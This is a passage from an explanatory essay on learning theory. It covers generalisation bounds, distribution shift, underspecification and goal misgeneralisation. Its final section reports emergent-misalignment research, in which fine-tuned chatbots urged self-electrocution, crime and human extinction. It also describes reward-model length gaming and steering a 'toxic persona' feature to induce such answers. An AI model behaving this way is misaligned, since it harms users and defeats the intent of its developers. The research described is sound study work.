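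But the network may have a much shorter description. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a simple procedure in which we train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress it, and put the size of the compressed file into the formula. (An ordinary file needs a small extra term, 2 ln C, to meet the condition on the code.) The compressed network must still do well on the examples, since the bound applies to that version. We also can't design the code after training, because we could then give the finished network a one-bit description and repeat the trick behind the rigged class.

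PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to collections of models. Many weights can change a little without affecting the outputs, so it is wasteful to spend bits on their last digits. We choose a distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard form, for losses between 0 and 1:

average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

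The quantity KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q away from P. It is zero if the examples changed nothing, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that have low probability under P.

### Networks that fit random labels

For a long time bounds of these kinds explained little about neural networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this hard to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with one chosen at random, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. They then trained ordinary image networks on the relabeled photographs without changing any settings.

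A network with about 1.6 million weights fitted all the random labels. On new images it was right 9.8 percent of the time, about as often as someone guessing among ten categories. With the true labels, the same network also fitted its training images perfectly, and it was right on 86 percent of new ones. Another network learned 95 percent of the randomised labels on ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories. The networks also fitted the labels when the images were replaced with random noise.

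This is a problem for any bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples, as bounds based on VC dimension do. With random labels, the gap between training error and true error is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large. The bound is the same with correct labels, because the class and the number of images are the same, but the actual gap is then only 14 points.

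Regularisation, which means techniques that discourage overly complicated fits, did not explain the difference. Two such techniques together raised the network's accuracy on new images from 86 to 89 percent, which helped but left most of its success unexplained. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that in most of the experiments the networks fitted random labels extremely well even with regularisation.

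One possible fix was to count only the rules that training would produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this fails in some cases. A uniform convergence bound, like the one for finite classes above, must hold for every rule in a set on the same sample. If one rule does well in general but badly on that sample, the bound must be loose for every rule in the set. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) develops the argument by defining the tightest possible bound of this type and proving that it is vacuous in the settings studied, including some with simple linear classifiers. It leaves open whether such bounds could work when training includes explicit regularisation.

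Wilson argues that none of this required rethinking generalisation, because compression and PAC-Bayes bounds can distinguish a network fitted to true labels from one fitted to random labels, which VC dimension cannot do. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and recording a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so describing a model that reproduces all the random labels will almost always take about 166,000 bits. The compression formula then gives a gap of 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a model that has learned nothing useful. A network that has found the patterns in the true labels can have a much shorter description. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who in 2022 proved with 95 percent confidence that a network with millions of weights was wrong on at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

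The behaviour is not special to neural networks. Wilson fits points with a polynomial of degree 150 and penalises the higher powers more heavily than the lower ones. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also pass through every point of pure noise. A large class of functions does no harm if the preference for simple fits is strong enough.

Wilson is right that the tools existed, but they answer only part of the question. A compression bound certifies a trained network only once someone has found a short description of it. The bound does not explain why training finds networks that compress well, and Wilson calls it an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that the random-label experiments do not show that deep networks generalise badly, but that an informative bound has to use something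 beyond the architecture, such as compression or the structure of the data.

### A bound for pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The tokens are not independent, since each depends on the ones before it. One solution is to treat whole documents as the independent examples, but a modern language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Researchers did obtain non-vacuous bounds using documents as examples, by compressing models more than a hundredfold, but the compression badly damaged the models' performance.

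Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, work with single tokens instead. They hold the preceding words fixed at each position in the training text and consider which tokens the same source might have produced next. They use the model's loss on the tokens that actually occurred to bound its average loss on these possible tokens, without assuming that the tokens are independent.

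The proof works for models trained on about twenty tokens per weight, the ratio that makes best use of computing power. If each weight takes 3 bits after rounding, the description comes to 0.15 bits per token, compared with 1.6 million bits per example for the earlier network. Because a good model's loss varies little from token to token, Finzi and colleagues also get a tighter bound than the simple formula gives.

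In a typical case, the calculated bound on the loss for new tokens is about 3.8 nats, which is 1.8 above the training loss of 2. A loss of L nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of e⁻ᴸ, so the training loss means a probability of about 14 percent and the bound means about 2 percent. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give 0.002 percent, so the bound is much better than chance, though still far from the measured performance. In tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, the bound improved as the models got larger.

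The bound covers only new tokens in contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to whole passages that a model writes. A limit on the average surprise of single tokens is therefore little help to a user trying to judge a chatbot's medical advice.

### A bound for learning from checked answers

The most relevant recent result is about improving a model with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training on a model with billions of weights.

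The base model is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, which stay frozen. Only the adjustment that the new training makes to the model therefore needs describing, and three stages keep that description short.

1. They train a "teacher" with ordinary reinforcement learning and a fairly large set of adjustable weights. Its size does not count towards the bound, because the bound depends only on the final model and not on how anyone found it.
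2. They train a "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers, a process called distillation. The student can adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all.
3. They round each of those numbers to one of five values. A standard compression method then stores the whole adjustment in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, about a kilobyte at most.

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as a second input, which makes the model a fixed function again, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. They estimate the student's accuracy from 64 attempts at each of 4,096 problems and then subtract the gap the theorem allows.

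Putting their figures into their formula, with 95 percent confidence, gives the following gaps:

| Type of problem | Number of problems | Bits in the adjustment | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy but 9 to 51 points above the base model's. This proves that, in all four areas, the training taught the model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind.

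The compressed students keep between 84 and 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy, and the guarantee does not apply to the more accurate teachers. When the team tried an ordinary adapter (a small add-on for adjusting a model) on the same base model, the bounds were vacuous however coarsely they rounded the numbers. Nobody has yet shown that such extreme compression works for models many times larger without losing too much accuracy.

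Qwen3.5 had already learned from an enormous amount of text before this training began. To use this method, Zhu and colleagues did not have to know what that text contained or what it had done to the model, but the proof does require that the base model be independent of the problems in the sample. The mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, two years before the model, so the earlier training may have included some of them. If it did, the measured accuracy could be too high, and the bound would not correct for this because it counts only the bits in the adjustment.

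Bazinet and colleagues certify a model without changing it. They train a simpler surrogate model with a good bound on its own error rate, then measure how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs, which need no labels. If the surrogate is wrong at most 5 percent of the time and the models disagree at most 3 percent of the time, the original is wrong at most 8 percent of the time. They have done this for several networks, including GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on classifying product reviews.

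Testing a finished model on fresh examples sometimes certifies it better than these bounds do. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, derive a bound from the internal features that a language model uses. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model on fresh examples would give a tighter bound, but they aim to explain why the model generalises.

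### What the bounds leave out

All these results assume something about how the data arise, and most assume that the examples are i.i.d. Web text often violates this assumption because it contains many copies of the same material. If our 10,000 examples are really 100 different examples that each appear 100 times, we should put 100 into the formula. The gap for a model of 1,000 bits then rises from 0.19 to 1.9, which is vacuous. The bounds can also fail by chance, and with δ = 0.05 there is up to a 5 percent chance that the sample was misleading and the stated limit is false.

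A limit on the average error does not restrict which answers are wrong, so a dangerous model can satisfy it. If the condition that keeps its answers safe fails for one question in a million, the model could give a dangerous answer to every such question and add only 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate. No bound in this section would reveal that. Valiant ignored unnatural inputs because they hardly ever occur, but that reason doesn't apply when people search for them, as they do when they try to jailbreak a chatbot.

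The bounds also require a computable score for each example. Zhu and colleagues could base theirs on mathematical answers, software tests and the results of database queries. The wisdom of medical advice is much harder to score, and the theorem guarantees only what the score rewards, which may be confident answers. Labels can also be wrong. If doctors approve a wrong answer in 5 percent of cases, a model with a low error rate against their labels agrees with them, including on many of their mistakes.

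Finally, the process that produces the inputs and scores has to stay the same. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools, and their bound does not apply to a new kind of problem unless somebody collects checked examples of it. Regret bounds don't require a stable environment, but they only compare a learner with alternatives.

### Sampling and control

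None of these assumptions requires anyone to control every example. Suppose a hospital trains a system on 10,000 questions that it draws at random from those patients asked last year and has doctors answer. If next year's patients ask the same kinds of questions, the sample meets the conditions of the theorem, even if nobody knows how common each question is.

Now suppose an editor selects the 10,000 clearest of last year's questions. The hospital has more control over the training experience than before, but it has lost the guarantee, because the clear questions are not a random sample of what patients ask. The system might do well on all the clear questions and badly on the muddled ones that patients also send.

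The fourth premise of the argument in the first section is therefore too strong for statistical guarantees. It says that nobody can know what training did to a system without controlling all of its experience and being able to predict the effects. A compression bound can be calculated without either, by someone who knows how the sample was produced and measures the training error and the length of the description after training.

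This knowledge is still a hard condition to meet for a general chatbot. Its developers gather text from the web rather than sampling the conversations that users will have next year, and those conversations have no fixed distribution to sample from.

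## What happens when inputs differ from the training data?

The bounds in the previous section assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Researchers call a difference between these distributions a distribution shift. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on an office mailbox, where nearly all the messages are professional, and then used at home. Emails from friends look quite unlike office mail, so the filter may throw many of them away.

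### Kinds of shift

A shift can change how often different inputs appear, which answers are right for them, or both. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes several patterns. The examples in the table concern a model that reads patients' questions and decides whether each needs urgent care.

| Kind of shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The right answer to each question | How common each question is | More patients ask about travel vaccines in June |
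| Label shift | What urgent and non-urgent questions look like | The share of questions that are urgent | An epidemic makes more patients seriously ill |
| Concept shift | Nothing in particular | The right answer to the same question | Researchers find that a common drug combination is dangerous |
| Subpopulation shift | The task | The mix of groups | The service opens in a town with many elderly people |

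Terms such as "covariate shift" only describe how the data has changed. A method designed for covariate shift depends on the correct output for each input staying the same, so anyone using it needs a reason to believe this is true.

Developers can sometimes correct for a change in how common each kind of input is. If questions about travel vaccines make up 2 percent of the training examples but 6 percent of the questions in June, they can count each of those examples three times. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching an error rate to a finished model, needs the same correction when the inputs change. When inputs are as varied as free text, it is difficult to estimate how much more or less common each kind has become.

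### Inputs that never occurred in training

Reweighting does not help with a kind of input that never occurred in training, because there are no examples to count more heavily. Suppose that 5 percent of the questions a system receives in use concern a new drug that no training example mentions. The training data would be the same if the correct answer to every question about the drug were reversed, so a learner that relies on those data alone would produce the same model either way.

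Any answer this model gives about the drug is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its errors on these questions therefore add up to 5 percentage points across the two worlds, so its overall error rate is at least 2.5% in at least one of them, even if it answers every other question perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this result support mismatch impossibility, where the support is the set of inputs that can occur.

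This argument, like the no-free-lunch theorems, applies to both controlled and uncontrolled training data, but it uses only two possible worlds instead of an average over all rules.

A neural network still returns an answer when an input differs from its training data. Many networks approximate curves with straight segments, and the outermost segments continue indefinitely. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of ten units to compute x² from examples between −1 and 4. Its largest error within that range was 0.27. Outside that range, the network's straight segments cannot follow the curve. Even a line that matched the curve's value and slope at x = 4 would give 64 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. More examples between −1 and 4 would make the network more accurate in that range but would not make its output curve further out.

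Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a structure equivalent to the process that generated the data. That holds if "generalises" means having no error. If a specification allows some error, an approximation can be good enough slightly outside the training distribution, but we can't infer from its accuracy inside the distribution how far outside it will remain good enough.

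### The Ben-David bound

New inputs usually overlap with the old ones, so we can ask how much worse a model might do in the new setting. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave what became the standard answer for yes-or-no questions. For every rule h in a hypothesis class,

error in use ≤ error in the training setting + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the training setting and the setting of use differ with respect to this class of rules. Any two rules in the class may disagree at one rate in training and at another in use, and d is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of rules.

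The shared-rule error λ measures how well one rule can serve both settings. Each rule in the class has an error in the training setting and an error in use. λ is the smallest sum of these two errors for any single rule, and h* is the rule that achieves it.

The proof compares h with h* in three steps.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The error of h in use is therefore at most the error of h* in use plus their rate of disagreement in use.
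2. By the definition of d, that rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than the rate in the training setting.
3. In the training setting, the two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

These add up to the error of h in the training setting, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of the two errors of h*. For example, suppose the urgent-care model is wrong on 3 percent of questions at the hospital where it learned, ½d is 4 percentage points, and λ is 2 percentage points. The model will then be wrong on at most 9 percent of questions at the new clinic.

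Developers can estimate d without knowing any right answers. They collect questions from both places and search for the classifier that best tells which place each question came from. They consider only classifiers that flag a question when two particular rules in the class disagree about it. If the best classifier misclassifies 48 percent of the questions from each place, ½d is about 1 − 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.04. If it makes no mistakes, ½d is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

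The estimate depends on the class as well as on the questions. Redko and colleagues show two samples that a straight line can't separate but a curve separates fairly well, so the richer class gives a larger divergence for the same data. This is a serious problem for large networks, because a network that can fit random labels can also learn to separate almost any two finite samples. The estimate of ½d would then be close to 1 even if both samples came from the same hospital.

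One workaround is to train a network so that an input's source can't be identified from the network's internal features. That lowers the divergence measured on those features, but it can raise λ, because a model without information about the clinic can't be right in both clinics if they need different decisions.

### Why the shared-rule error needs new labels

Unlabeled questions from the new clinic don't reveal λ. Suppose the clinic treats newborns and its records list temperature and symptoms but not age. A temperature of 38.5 °C is rarely an emergency in an adult, but in a newborn it needs urgent attention. The babies' records might look much like the adults', so d would be small, but no single rule would give the right decision for both groups. The developers would find this out only when somebody who knows the right decisions labeled some of the new records.

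Once such labels are available, the old data may soon stop being worth using. In the analysis that Redko and colleagues describe, this happens at roughly V/A² new labels, where V is the VC dimension of the class and A is the sum of the divergence and shared-rule terms. With V = 10 and A = 0.1, that is about 1,000 labels. After that, adding examples from the old hospital makes the result worse.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) showed that a learner can't guarantee success just by studying the unlabeled inputs more closely. Two quantities matter: the divergence between the training inputs and the inputs in use, and λ, the lowest combined error that any one of the rules under consideration achieves on both. If only one of these is small, then for any learner, however many examples it is given, there is a problem on which it has at least a 50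 percent chance of being wrong about at least half of the inputs in use. This is true even if the right answer to every input stays the same.

An example using the whole numbers from 1 to 100 shows why a small divergence isn't enough. Every rule in the class answers "no" below some number and "yes" from that number upwards. The training inputs are the odd numbers, and the right answer to all of them is "no". The inputs in use are the even numbers, for which the right answer is always "no" in world A and always "yes" in world B.

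Any two rules in this class disagree on an unbroken run of numbers. The counts of odd and even numbers in such a run differ by at most one, and there are fifty of each in total, so ½d is only 0.02. In world A, the rule that never answers "yes" is right about everything, so λ is 0. In world B, the best shared rule answers "yes" only to 100, which is wrong for 49 of the 50 even numbers, so λ is 0.98. The rule that never answers "yes" has no training error in world B but is wrong about every input in use. Its error in use is therefore 1, which equals the bound of 0 + 0.02 + 0.98.

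Suppose two worlds have opposite correct answers for every even number. In both, a learner receives the same data, odd numbers labeled "no" and even numbers without labels. Any answer it gives about an even number is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates on even numbers in the two worlds add up to 1, and at least one of them is a half or more.

A small λ isn't enough. Suppose the training inputs are the numbers from 1 to 50, all with the answer "no", and the inputs in use are the numbers from 51 to 100. The right answers for the inputs in use could be all "no" or all "yes". In either case, a single rule in the class gives the right answer for every number from 1 to 100, so λ is 0. The training data is the same in both cases, so the learner again can't distinguish them. This time ½d is 1, because the rule that answers "yes" from 51 upwards and the rule that always answers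 "no" agree on every training input and disagree on every input in use.

Even under stronger assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger. Ben-David and Urner find this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, where they assume that the training setting and the new one are very closely related and that a small class of candidate rules contains the true rule for the new setting. However, most of the examples can be unlabeled ones from the new setting, which are often much cheaper to collect.

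### When old data are enough

Many models still perform well after a considerable shift, though bounds based on divergence rarely predict this. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) explains some of these successes by assuming that the two settings share a suitable set of features. For example, we might have two measurements for each patient and know that one of them is enough for the right decision in both settings, but not which one. The data determine what we still need to find out.

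- If only one measurement separates the urgent cases from the others in the old data, we can choose it without looking at the new setting.
- If both measurements do so, but on one of them the new patients fall far from all the old ones, unlabeled data from the new setting are enough to rule that measurement out.
- If both measurements separate the old cases and place the new patients near old ones, but lead to opposite decisions, we need some labels from the new setting. A few will do, since they only have to settle which measurement to use.

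When the old data are enough, the guarantee holds even if the new patients differ from all the old patients on the other measurement. This doesn't contradict the support mismatch result, which allows the answers to new inputs to be anything. Here the assumption about the measurements restricts those answers, so the guarantee is only as good as our reason for making that assumption.

### Learners that can refuse

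Another approach lets the learner decline to give a model. In Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner receives labeled examples from the old setting and unlabeled inputs from the new one. It either accepts and returns a model, or rejects. Two conditions must hold, each with a high probability that the user chooses:

- if the learner accepts, the model's error in the new setting is at most ε;
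- if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts.

The first condition holds wherever the new inputs come from, so it doesn't require the shift to be mild. Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting every input.

For a linear boundary, one way to do this is to find the region where the answer is still uncertain. Many lines usually fit the old examples, but they lie close together and give different answers only in a narrow strip or wedge. If hardly any new inputs fall there, all the lines give nearly the same answers in the new setting, and the learner can accept. If many do, it rejects. A more general method compares the averages of the features, and of products of several features, in the two settings and rejects if they differ too much.

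Klivans and colleagues prove that this is feasible for several simple classes and very slow for some others. In the table, d is the number of features, s is the size of a tree, and k is the number of linear boundaries. The running times omit constants and smaller factors in the exponents.

| Class of rules | Distribution of the old inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One linear boundary through the origin | Bell-shaped and similar | A fixed power of d/ε |
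| Any one linear boundary | Gaussian | d^(log(1/ε)) |
| Regions with k linear boundaries | Gaussian, or random yes-or-no features | d^(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees | Random yes-or-no features | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone rules, where turning a feature on never changes "yes" to "no" | Random yes-or-no features | At least 2^d |
| Convex regions, which have no dents or holes | Gaussian | At least 2^d |

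When the data doesn't shift, learning a monotone rule or a convex region from d features takes about 2^√d steps. Checking that such a rule still works in a new setting is far harder, taking about 2^d steps. With 100 features, learning takes roughly a thousand steps and checking takes about 10³⁰.

The user still has to assume something about the right answers. The basic version assumes that one rule in the class is correct in both settings. A more general version drops this assumption, but its limit on the error includes a multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no such learner can avoid this. In the example with even numbers, no test of the inputs could distinguish world A from world B. The method is also far from being applicable to chatbots, since none of the classes in the table consists of large neural networks and web text is not Gaussian.

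### Equal test scores, different models

The results so far concern what data can establish in principle. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) examined what ordinary training produces. They trained many copies of a model on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then compared the copies on the usual test and on "stress tests" that imitate the conditions a model would meet in use.

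In one experiment, 50 image networks all scored about 76 percent on the usual ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Similar differences appeared in models that read eye scans and photographs of skin, process language, and predict kidney injury from health records. The eye-scan models, for example, did about equally well on images from familiar types of camera but differed more on images from a type that was not in the training data.

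D'Amour and colleagues called this condition underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many different models the developers end up with. The developers in these experiments controlled the data completely, in that every copy received the same examples, but a seemingly unimportant random number still affected how the model behaved after a shift.

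Underspecification can occur even in linear models. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors and other instruments. On data from a later period, the models had similar average errors, similarly reliable uncertainty estimates, and similar robustness to added noise. Yet their predictions differed, and the size and direction of the difference depended on the temperature. This shows that three standard kinds of test can miss a systematic difference between models. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because Žliobaitė chose the sensors so that the models would rely on different evidence.

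Žliobaitė recommends training several acceptable models and checking whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, because two models that give different values for the same temperature can't both be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models may share a bias. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of neural networks on a wave-like function, using queries far from the training data. A learner that had found the exact rule could have used the data to answer 56.3 percent of these queries correctly, but the networks were confidently wrong on them.

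### Shortcuts and the CoinRun experiment

Some underspecified models depend on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but not everywhere, such as the water behind a water bird. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training photographs but only 50 percent of the photographs classified after training. A classifier that relies on the background alone would be wrong on 5 percent of the training photographs and half of the later ones.

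If the background matches the label in 95 percent of photographs from every training source, a learner cannot tell from the data that the background is unreliable. If the match is 95 percent in one source and 70 percent in another, the learner can look for features that work equally well in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes several methods for doing this, including one that minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. These methods protect only against the kinds of change that the training sources contain, so choosing the data carefully can help a great deal, provided someone knows what needs to vary.

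A system can also pursue the wrong goal when its inputs differ from the training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The network received a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the team put the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so the network hadn't lost its skill at the game.

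Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system remains competent after a shift but pursues something other than what its developers intended. In their coin experiment, the reward was correct throughout, since the system was always rewarded for reaching the coin. But going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward in every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small percentage of the training levels, the system went right instead of to the coin much less often. They could make this change because they already knew which two goals the original training levels had failed to separate.

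In a related example from 2022, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave the language model Gopher sample dialogues in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked a pointless question, such as what the value of 6 was, before answering. The samples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something first.

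Training a chatbot on human preferences can cause a shift of its own. Developers collect people's judgments of some answers, train a reward model to predict these judgments, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. As the chatbot changes, it produces answers unlike those that people judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives length as an example. People may prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications, and the reward model may learn to favour length. The chatbot then learns to pad its answers. As in CoinRun, the training examples didn't separate what the developers wanted from something that usually went with it, but here the reward itself is wrong.

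### Can anyone sample the human world?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that shift is unavoidable for any system that deals with people. Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if averaging over one long enough history gives the same result as averaging across all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round and ends up with almost nothing.

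In their view, human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a much deeper way. They conclude that nobody can ever sample that behaviour and its surroundings adequately, that the data a system receives in use will always go beyond the training distribution, and that a low training error therefore does not guarantee future performance.

This conclusion doesn't follow from non-ergodicity alone. In the gamble, the two outcomes have the same probabilities in every round, so somebody who has watched a thousand rounds can estimate the chances in the next one very well. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. Their argument depends on the distribution continuing to change, which is plausible for human affairs whether or not they are ergodic.

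A guarantee can also survive a change in the distribution. If the right answers stay the same and no set of inputs becomes more than one percentage point more common, a model's error rate can't rise by more than one point. So Landgrebe and Smith need to show both that the two distributions will differ and that the difference is so large, or so uncertain, that nobody can put a useful limit on it.

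That description is reasonable for a general chatbot, and even tests that need only unlabeled inputs can't be run on next year's conversations until they arrive. The argument is much weaker for a narrow system in a stable setting, such as a sensor on a production line. It also doesn't affect guarantees that hold for every input, however often it occurs, such as the cap on a recommended dose.

Landgrebe and Smith also expect that tests with constantly renewed, unpublished material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training. Some of their evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, partly because models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro,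 which includes code that was never public, leading models scored about 23 percent when it came out in 2025.

The lower score partly reflects longer and harder tasks, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge. Their own figures also count against the forecast, because a model that solves 23 percent of such problems can handle a good deal of unfamiliar material. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark had therefore understated the model's ability on those problems. Models have improved considerably since 2025, and people now use them every day on private code and documents that were not in any training data. The forecast is already wrong about what machines can do, but this does not refute Landgrebe and Smith's point about guarantees.

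## How can narrow or harmless-looking data change behaviour broadly?

Developers often adapt a model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They usually choose these examples and could read every one, so they have far more control over this stage than over the earlier training on web text. Since 2025, however, researchers have found that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of one narrow task can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

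### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chatbot models. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recall that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026.

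The best-known figure is that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions Betley's team picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is the fairer estimate. That is still high for a model whose new training consisted only of code.

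*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two control sets that help isolate the cause. The first contained secure code, and models trained on it did not become misaligned, so the effect doesn't come from fine-tuning on code as such. The second contained the same flawed answers as the original set, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. Models trained on this set did not become misaligned either, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The second set differed from the original only in the requests, which changed whether the answer deceived the user.

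This second control may not prevent misalignment as fully as it first seemed to. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of open models by Dickson found that the "educational" version raised misalignment above its original level, though by less than the plain insecure code did.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that it doesn't require code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Only the models trained on wrong answers became misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

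Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the team classed as incoherent instead of misaligned, and this may explain part of the difference.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for producing its own wrong answers, rather than giving it wrong answers to copy, and it also became misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the team suspected that the training was drawing on something the model had already learned.

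### The character explanation

Web text contains villains, swindlers and sarcastic advice-givers as well as helpful experts. To predict such text well, a language model has to represent what each kind of character tends to write. If developers then fine-tune the model on wrong answers, training will strengthen anything in the network that makes wrong answers more likely, including its representation of a malicious character. That character also tends to recommend crimes and talk about ruling the world, so these outputs become more likely too.

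In the CoinRun experiment, going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. Similarly, the training examples here fit both "give bad advice about cars" and "answer as a malicious character would". Which of the two a network learns depends on its inductive bias. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is much easier for a network to reach than the narrow one.

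Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features, to identify 2.1 million of them. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then turned each one up or down. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other strongest features were related to sarcasm.

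Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in previously well-behaved models. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If they are right, uncontrolled web text partly determined how the carefully chosen fine-tuning examples affected the models.

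The character that training answers express matters as well as their accuracy. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open models on answers in the voice of an evil character, and compared them with models trained on merely incorrect advice. The incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment, and the evil voice produced far more. Training on the evil voice also left the models' scores on a test of general knowledge nearly unchanged, so the bad answers didn't come from a loss of ability. But these training answers were openly malicious, which makes the result less surprising than the result with insecure code.

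Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested the idea more directly by inventing characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The team trained models in two stages:

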